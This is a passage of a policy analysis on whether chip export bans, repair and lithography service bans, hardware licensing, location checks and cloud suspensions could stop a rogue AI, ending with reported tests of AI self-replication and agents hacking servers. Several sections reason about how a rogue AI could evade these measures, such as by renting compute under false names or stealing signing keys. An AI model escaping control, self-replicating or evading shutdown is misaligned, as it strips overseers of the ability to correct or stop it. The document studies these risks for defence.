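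A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), found about a dozen small companies repairing these chips. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years and took on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another had switched from renting out GPUs and could repair up to 200 a month, charging about a tenth of the original price. They replaced fans and broken parts, and diagnosed and repaired circuit boards and GPU memory.

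An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repairers' orders suggest otherwise, and Nvidia has an interest in discouraging them. Together, the two companies could repair about 8,400 chips a year, equal to between 0.5 and 2.8 percent of the total that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

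People in the industry told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That would mean 20 to 50 percent need repair each year, far more than the field studies found. These people may mostly see chips that are broken or have run around the clock in poor conditions. A GPU that needs repair can go back into use if somebody nearby can fix it for a tenth of its price.

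The Chinese repair trade probably makes a worldwide halt look less effective than it would be. Repairers there work near a large electronics industry, and smugglers were still bringing in new chips that could replace any that nobody could fix. Under a worldwide halt, parts that only Nvidia makes would have to come from dead GPUs, but repairers would also have a growing supply of them and years of practice.

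### Service on chip-making machines

Withholding maintenance from chip factories affects only future chips. It works faster than refusing to sell new machines, because a factory depends every day on the machines it already has. *USMCA enters annual review* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, lists what these machines need after installation: regular calibration, consumables, software updates, component repairs and visits from engineers. TrendForce thinks a service ban could have a more lasting effect than a sales ban. Factories could stockpile parts or hire other companies to maintain the machines, but those companies may struggle to replace the precision components and proprietary software.

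The machines in dispute are ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) models, which print circuits through a thin layer of water. They are a generation older than its extreme ultraviolet machines, which ASML has never been allowed to ship to China. In 2024, the Netherlands began requiring a licence for spare parts and software updates for some machines that ASML had already sold there (Digital Watch, *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions*). The Dutch government still allows service, unlike the United States (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*).

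The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go much further. It would stop sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, and their maintenance there, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* (2026). It would press allies to adopt the same rules and let the United States act alone if they don't. The Dutch government opposed the bill in May, IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) reported. By August, Washington was preparing to push the Netherlands towards a near-total ban, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). The act was still a bill in October, when IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

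A government that wanted to halt AI chip production worldwide could use the same method against a foundry that refused to stop. TSMC depends on ASML's engineers too, and the United States could press the Netherlands to withdraw them. There are no public figures on how long an advanced factory would maintain its output without service. Stockpiled parts would presumably keep it running for some time, so this method would be slow.

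In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, Zhang (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has a financial reason to argue this. The GPU repairers lend the argument some support, since a dozen companies took up the work that Nvidia couldn't legally do. But a lithography machine is far harder to keep running than a GPU, and repairers can't salvage spare parts for one from dead chips.

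## Can delivered chips be disabled remotely?

Even if suppliers withheld new chips and repairs, most existing accelerators would keep running for years. Some researchers and lawmakers want to address this with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on its use or limit it. Some of these would only show where a chip is, while others would let a government or supplier disable it after its sale.

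### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the permit to a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computing. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its owner gets another permit. The permit is a small file that the owner can load by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

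Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version that measures use in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Each licence contains a chip's identity number, an allowance of cycles and a serial number. The regulator signs the licence with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. The system works as follows:

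1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, by email or through a website.
2. The regulator checks that the owner may use them and signs a licence for each.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the serial number, so the licence can't be used twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
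5. The chip subtracts cycles from the allowance as it works.
6. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops and looks for another licence. Without one, it refuses to compute.

The regulator never sends a shutdown command. It disables a chip by not signing the next licence, which works even if the owner has disconnected the chip from every network. The cost is delay. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, and an H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second:

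10^15 ÷ 1.7 billion per second ≈ 590,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

An AI could move to another data centre long before the chips' licences ran out, so suspending its cloud account is far better when it has one. Licensing would be more useful against hardware that the AI or its helper owns.

The regulator would also need to know which chips to stop. A cloud provider would normally hold valid licences for all its chips, so an AI renting some of them under a false name would be unaffected. If nobody knew where the AI was, the regulator could withhold every licence, but that would also stop chips used by hospitals and banks. It could instead renew licences only for owners who had searched their machines, though the search might take longer than a week.

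### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari sorted 20 ways of governing AI hardware into four groups by readiness. Those that already work, such as export controls, inspections and cloud suspensions, mostly act on people and companies, while those that act on the chip itself are less mature.

| Mechanism | What it does | Ansari's rating | How it would reach chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks based on response time | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Software |
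| Remote disablement by withholding licences | Stops or slows a chip | Needs research and development | Firmware, according to Petrie; sturdier versions need new chips |
| Embedded off-switches | Stop parts of a chip when its licence expires | Needs research and development | New chips |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | Enforce agreed rules on the chip | Needs research and development | New chips |
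| Joint approval of training by several governments | Blocks a training run unless all of them sign | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Petrie was more optimistic about licensing. He estimated that engineers could build a basic firmware version in three months and a more robust version in six, and that chips already sold could receive it within a year. Nvidia's H100 apparently has the necessary foundations, because it checks that its firmware is genuine and rejects outdated versions. No chipmaker has announced such an update in the two and a half years since. Ansari notes that the H100's security features were designed for sharing machines safely in the cloud and don't protect the chip from someone who physically holds it. The two estimates differ largely because Petrie described a first version that would hinder most owners, and Ansari rated a system that could withstand a hostile state.

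Someone also has to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring installation by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. The last two incentives would disappear during a halt to chip deliveries and repairs, so a government that wanted both measures should get the firmware installed first. Smugglers and anyone knowingly helping a rogue AI would have no reason to install it.

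Embedded off-switches would be harder to avoid. Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, in which thousands of small security blocks each control an essential part of the chip and stop it when the allowance runs out. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. Ansari thinks each block would need more than 40,000 transistors to be protected well enough.

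Flexible hardware guarantees, known as FlexHEG, would put the checks in a second processor, which sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going in and out. It could cap the number of operations, record which data a developer used for training, or require an up-to-date licence. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version would work, but they expect strong physical security to take several years.

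Most of these designs target training, but a rogue AI with a copy of its weights needs only inference. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out a comprehensive way to govern inference compute. A licence that counts clock cycles avoids this problem because it limits training and inference equally.

### How long would new chips take to spread?

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that another four years would pass before the controls were widespread. The second figure looks long at recent growth rates. If every chip sold after a certain date had the controls, and the stock of compute grew g-fold a year, their share of the stock after t years would be:

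share = 1 − 1 ÷ g^t

| Yearly growth of the stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 2.6-fold (past year) | 62% | 85% | 98% |

Controlled chips could make up most of the world's compute within a year or two of their launch, or between 2029 and 2032 if development began now. But the older chips would still exist. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the 41 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026 would become about 170 million in 18 months, all without the new controls. An AI that needs only eight could run on these older chips.

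A halt to deliveries would also stop the controls from spreading, since they arrive only with new chips.

### Nvidia's location checks

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so:

distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

A reply within two thousandths of a second puts the chip at most 300 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have been busy. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't show where a missing chip has gone. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

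In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, the free tool Huang mentioned to the Senate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists its functions as mapping a customer's GPUs, monitoring their health and cryptographically verifying their integrity. None of these functions turns a chip off. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised GPU clouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips to US export inspectors.

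The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were worth five H100s, they would make up about 1 percent of the world's running compute. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain what happens to operators that refuse. It also cites an estimate that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, and says that only Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support the signed reports the tool relies on.

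A location check doesn't show who is using the chip. If a rogue AI rented servers in Virginia, the chips would pass the check because they would be where their owner had declared them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Bill Foster and other lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require location checks or something similar for exported AI chips. Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, originally wanted regulators to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

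The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be a software check or a periodic inspection of the building that houses the chip. The Department could require stronger mechanisms after an assessment due within two years and a further period of up to two years. If the bill became law this month, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

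The Act is not yet law, but it may be soon. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support on 3 December for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed and reports that congressional leaders could release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

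The Act would do little against a rogue AI on American servers. Its requirement applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

### The dispute over kill switches

In summer 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that unnamed American experts had found location tracking and a remote shutdown function in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim. In a public statement that August, it also opposed adding kill switches in future, arguing that attackers could exploit them.

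China had other reasons to steer buyers away from the H20, such as promoting its own chipmakers, so its accusation is weak evidence that the chip has a hidden kill switch. But it shows that even the suspicion of one can be used against an American supplier.

Critics often compare these proposals with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to listen in. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) notes that researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later, and argues that the Chip Security Act would also build a point of failure into technology that banks and power grids depend on. He concedes that a kill switch puts the availability of machines at risk, rather than the secrecy of messages as the Clipper chip did.

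He says the 1994 flaw let outsiders exploit the government's access, but the flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published that year let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The closest parallel for AI chips would be a licensing system that restricts law-abiding owners but not the people it was meant to stop.

Supporters of the Act reply that reporting a location is very different from switching a chip off. CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that chips already send data on their temperature and power use, and that prototype location checks already run on H100s. It also objects that the industry wants proof at global scale before the checks can be deployed, and that this makes proof impossible. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's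 representatives told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

O'Grady's claim that the Act mandates a kill switch is overstated. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft puts off slowing chips down until after a feasibility study and tells the Commerce Department to ensure the mechanisms add no exploitable flaws. His objection applies much better to offline licensing, which would create such a switch.

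### If someone else controls the switch

An attacker who stole the regulator's private key could sign valid licences for any chip, so a rogue AI with the key could keep its own hardware running. If an attacker instead stopped the regulator from issuing licences, everyone's chips would stop as their licences ran out. With week-long licences, the regulator would have about a week to recover. Longer licences would allow more time for repairs, but they would also let a rogue AI run for longer before its chips stopped.

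Petrie suggests that several regulators could have to sign each licence, or a fraction of them such as two out of three. Suppose each regulator has a 1 percent chance of losing its key in a given year, and a 1 percent chance of being out of action when an owner needs a licence:

| Signatures needed | Thief can issue licences | Nobody can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| The only regulator's | 1% | 1% |
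| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two out of three regulators to agree is better than relying on a single regulator on both counts, but only if the regulators fail independently. If all three used the same software, an AI that could break into one could probably break into the others.

Sharing control would also ease a political objection. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a switch held mainly by the United States, and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can't shut down a member's plants. Some researchers have proposed requiring a majority of a group of governments, or all of them, to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

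If the regulator's signing key were stolen, recovery would depend on where the chip keeps the matching public key. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip designer could replace the public key with an update, although owners would have to install it on every chip. The designer's ability to do this makes its own signing key at least as valuable to a thief as the regulator's. The embedded off-switches have the public key built permanently into the circuits to protect it from tampering, so no update could replace it, and a thief could keep licensing those chips for as long as they worked.

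## Does using these levers weaken them?

A cloud suspension or a halt to chip deliveries works only on someone who depends on the supplier. Each use gives the target, and anyone watching, a reason to depend on that supplier less. If enough of them do so, the next cut-off will affect fewer machines.

Suppose that losing its cloud provider would cost a company $50 million, and that keeping a second provider ready costs $1 million a year and would prevent the whole loss. The second provider is worth paying for if:

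yearly chance of a cut-off × $50 million > $1 million

A second provider is worth paying for once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 2 percent. A company that has never heard of a cut-off might put the chance at one in a thousand, an expected loss of $50,000 a year, and decide against a second provider. If it raises its estimate to 3 percent after news of a cut-off, the expected loss becomes $1.5 million and it pays for the second provider, although nothing about its current one has changed.

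By this reasoning, customers learn little from a cut-off they think could never happen to them. Most companies probably learned little from Parler's suspension, because they don't host threats of violence. But a company can't easily change its nationality, so a cut-off based on nationality worries every company from the same country.

### Sovereign clouds in Europe

A sovereign cloud is one that a country or region controls itself, so that no foreign company or government can switch it off. Two episodes made European customers take sovereign clouds more seriously. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court itself. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two strongest models, and Anthropic disabled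 both.

An executive at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT arm, cites the court's loss of Microsoft services and the restrictions on AI models as reasons why European companies and governments worry. Her view appears in IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters analysis. After the June order, Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea of a cut-off until that weekend. He was describing a sudden rise in how likely customers think a cut-off is.

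Christakis (2026), a law professor, argues that the order may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He may be right, but foreign customers can't check the US government's motives. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that politicians around the world panicked. The order is a close precedent for cutting off an AI on safety grounds, and it still led foreign customers to distrust American suppliers.

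Little money has followed. In April 2026, the European Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. The government of Catalonia hired T-Systems to build and run a sovereign cloud for about €400 million, according to Telecompaper's *T-Systems lands EUR 400 mln Catalan govt cloud contract*. Even if customers spent all of this in one year, it would be less than 1 percent of the European cloud market, which was €61 billion in 2024.

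Suppliers report much faster growth. T-Systems says demand for its sovereign clouds has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). Nextcloud, a German company that makes software for storing and sharing files, says its demand has risen fivefold since President Trump's second term began. Both companies are advertising their own products, and neither figure comes with a starting level. Procurement rules are better evidence of change. Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters have all put sovereignty requirements into recent tenders, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026).

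The Commission's tender opened in October 2025, after the prosecutor lost his account, but digital sovereignty had been an official aim for years. The cut-offs also can't explain why European providers stopped losing market share, because that happened three years earlier. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that their share of the European market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then levelled off. Synergy's figures end in 2024, so they can't show whether customers have moved since.

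Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports that the Commission wants European providers to reach 30 percent by 2035. They would have to grow about 8 percent a year faster than the market to double their share in nine years, but between 2017 and 2022 they grew about 12 percent a year slower.

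Some of the sovereign clouds also depend on foreign technology. The European Commission rates providers from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (an entirely European supply chain, from chips to software). Its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that three of the four winners reached level 3, which means nobody outside the EU can disrupt their service. The fourth, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached level 2 and relies partly on Google Cloud technology that European companies operate. None reached level 4, so a halt to chip deliveries would still affect them.

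An AI running on these clouds could still be suspended, because a European provider can stop a customer's machines just as Amazon can. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said one aim of its plans was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). In practice, control of the switch would move to European companies and courts. The US government couldn't order a German provider to act, so it would have to persuade the company or the German government.

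### Chinese accelerators

US policymakers have argued over this same problem since they first restricted chip sales to China. If China can't buy American chips, it has more reason to make its own. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this worry partly explains President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire thinks the decision was a mistake and argues that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is falling further behind.

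Huawei's chip production has grown faster than he expected. His middle forecast was 400,000 accelerators in 2025 and one million in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 and 1.5 million. But the chips are weak, so Huawei's 2026 production amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. Nvidia's data centre business took in that much every ten days in its latest quarter.

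Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, performs 2 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion, almost seven times as many. Epoch AI expects the ratio to grow to about 17.5 next year, as Nvidia's newer chips arrive. McGuire's comparison also gives a ratio of 17 for 2027, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both use the companies' published plans.

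The gap is smaller for running a finished model, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, reads 4 terabytes per second, half the B300's speed. Epoch AI guesses that it costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. If so, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar, though Nvidia's better software probably gives the B300 an advantage in practice.

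Huawei still needs foreign parts, above all high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI breaks down its 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Mostly South Korean memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

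Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of the stockpile to go into chips this year. The estimate of 240,000 may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume in late November. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

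SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, also can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese replacement until after 2030. TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. SMIC takes around eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

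Huawei released CANN, its software for programming Ascend chips, in 2018, four years before the first export controls. The main change afterwards was in demand. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count, and Nvidia's market share in China fell below 60 percent. Huang has since said that it has fallen to zero. Some of this shift happened because the Chinese government pressed data centres to buy domestic chips, so it doesn't show what customers would have chosen for themselves.

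Customers want more chips than Huawei can make. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips, but it and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek tried to train one model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

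The controls have therefore pushed China towards making its own chips while withholding the memory and machines it needs to do so, which is why they have stayed effective longer than a ban on finished chips alone would have. The United States has little leverage left from selling Nvidia chips, since it can't threaten to withhold what China no longer buys. China's dependence on foreign software may be the next to end. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese developers who work around the faults in Huawei's Ascend chips will help Huawei fix them, as American developers did for Nvidia.

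A small share of the world's compute can be plenty for a rogue AI. Huawei's 950PR chip has 128 GB of memory, so 13 could hold Kimi K3's weights, and 16 would leave room for conversations. At 16 chips per copy, this year's 750,000 chips could hold about 47,000 copies. A US halt to deliveries would not stop Huawei from making more.

### Customers that spread across clouds

The evidence on suspended cloud customers is much thinner and mostly concerns individual companies. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, while Microsoft was blocking its accounts. Railway announced a redesign that reduces Google Cloud to a backup.

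Railway was already well spread out before the suspension, with redundant connections between its three sets of machines. Khanduri and De Arkland say they had tested the software that directs its traffic against the loss of several machines, both in a trial setting and with real customers, but they hadn't removed its dependence on one provider. The suspension gave Railway a reason to finish a job that ordinary outages had started. Railway has announced the redesign but not completed it, and its plans still include Google, AWS and the many suppliers behind its own hardware.

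UniSuper, likewise, already had backups with another provider, so neither company went from one supplier to several because of a cut-off.

The largest shift towards multiple clouds in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which spread their models over more clouds to gain customers and computing capacity, not in response to cutoffs. They mostly chose the same three giant companies as before.

### Why both markets stay concentrated

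Customers who want to leave American cloud companies may not be able to afford it. Those companies spread the cost of data centres and software over far more customers than their rivals do, and many firms have built their systems around American services. Fortune cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43 percent of organisations said cost and performance mattered more to them than sovereignty. TelecomTV's *Europe’s cloud players are minnows on their home turf* reports Synergy's view that European providers are unlikely to gain market share overall and will have to settle for a niche.

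Worldwide figures support this. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* reports that Amazon's share slipped from a little over 32 percent in 2021 to just under 30 percent, while Microsoft and Google narrowed the gap. Customers who left Amazon mostly seem to have moved to another large American provider.

Manufacturing limits China's ability to replace Nvidia's chips. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's memory makers expand their production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. In another scenario, smugglers bring Huawei ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, and Huawei's output reaches 11 percent of Nvidia's.

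The concentration argument is strong as a forecast of market shares but less reassuring about a rogue AI, because one copy needs only a few servers, which a niche provider has. Repeated cut-offs could create dozens of new places that a US order can't reach, even if American companies kept 70 percent of the European market. Both levers would remain mostly effective for years against an AI that needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators to train a successor.

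How quickly these levers weaken probably depends on how governments use them. Chavez proposes that Washington set clear rules for when it will cut off allies' access to American AI, and eventually write them into law. If a published rule covered only AI systems that were out of their developers' control, an ordinary European bank that trusted the rule would have little reason to expect a cut-off.

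### Harm to bystanders

Mistaken cut-offs, like deliberate ones, push customers to rely less on the provider. Railway's accidental suspension prompted a redesign. Hospitals and banks on the same infrastructure lose access to records and payments when such mistakes happen.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a provider has a million business customers and one of them runs a rogue AI in a given year. If the provider's checks always catch it, but also wrongly flag one innocent customer in 100,000:

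1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 wrongful suspensions for each correct one

Some of those ten might be hosting companies, whose own customers would lose service too. Phoning each customer first would spare the innocent ones, but it would also warn a real rogue AI.

Rehearsals can also disrupt customers. If a provider briefly suspended a company like Railway every three months, and each recovery took eight hours as Railway's did, the company could lose 32 hours of service a year. Drills on an empty test account would avoid this and still test whether staff can find the right account and stop it quickly, but they wouldn't reveal hidden dependencies like Railway's, which appeared only when the whole account went down.

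A developer could instead agree to have its own AI service suspended at a quiet hour, with notice to the hospitals and banks that use it. Those customers would need another way to work during the suspension. DORA, the EU's law on the financial sector's resilience to computer failures, already pushes banks toward having such backups by making them watch their dependence on outside suppliers more closely. A hospital with a second cloud could keep treating patients through a drill or a false alarm.

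## When does AI-run compute escape both levers?

An AI could keep running after its cloud accounts are suspended and chip deliveries stop. How long depends on who owns its machines and who keeps them working. The table orders the possibilities by how much the AI still relies on people who could cut it off. The order is an inference from evidence on accounts, chips and repairs and from writing on AI that could survive without people. It isn't an established scale, and most of the lifetimes in the table are rough estimates.

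| Where the AI runs | What a suspension does | What a halt to chip deliveries does | How long the AI could last | Observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines its developer owns or rents | Stops it | Nothing | Until somebody notices and acts | Yes |
| Other people's accounts and servers | Stops the copies that somebody finds | Nothing | Days or weeks per machine | Only in tests |
| Machines it rents with its own money | Stops the accounts that a provider identifies | Raises its rent | As long as it can pay and stay hidden | Only single steps, in simplified tests |
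| Chips it owns through a company or helpers | Nothing | Makes growth difficult | Years | No |
| Machines in a country whose government protects it | Nothing, unless that government agrees | Slows its growth | Until the government changes its mind | No |
| Data centres and power plants without human workers | Nothing | Leaves it with chips that slowly fail | Probably more than a decade | No |
| Chips from its own factories | Nothing | Nothing | Indefinitely | No |

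An AI could skip stages. For example, a government could take in a stolen model that had never earned any money. An AI can also have copies at several stages at once, and stopping it then depends on stopping the copy that is hardest to reach.

### On the developer's machines

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment (a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running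 against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could complete software projects that take people days or weeks, but they were much worse at stealth and at anticipating what an opponent would do.

In its assessment about nine months ago, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could also redact information or quietly drop out of the assessment, although METR says no redaction was important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted.

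An AI at this stage depends on its developer for its chips, its electricity and usually its internet connection, so it lasts only until someone notices it. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A week would be more than enough time for an AI to copy its weights elsewhere, if it could reach them.

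### Can models copy themselves onto other machines?

To leave its developer's machines, an AI has to obtain its weights, find accelerators, install itself on them and keep its access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these skills separately with a benchmark called RepliBench. Some tasks require a model to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy compute from a cloud provider in a simplified setting.

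AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

A real escape requires every step to work without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI had a 60 percent chance of completing each of the four steps:

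0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

If it could try ten times without getting caught, its chance of succeeding at least once would be:

1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 75%

A provider that notices failed attempts can therefore make escape much less likely. The numbers are illustrative, because RepliBench's tasks are easier than the real steps. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model could copy itself in the real world, or would try to without being told.

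*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers told an AI agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, all in one run. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The servers were deliberately easy targets, each with one known type of weakness and no defences.

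| Model | Success rate without refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues excluded runs in which models refused the task when calculating their rates. That makes sense for estimating what a rogue AI could do, since it presumably wouldn't refuse. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results show that these agents could set up a model on someone else's server, but not that they could have stolen their own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI.

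In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to prepared machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. But in controlled tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 19 percent of first attacks, 9 percent of second attacks and 6 percent of third attacks. At those rates, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three.

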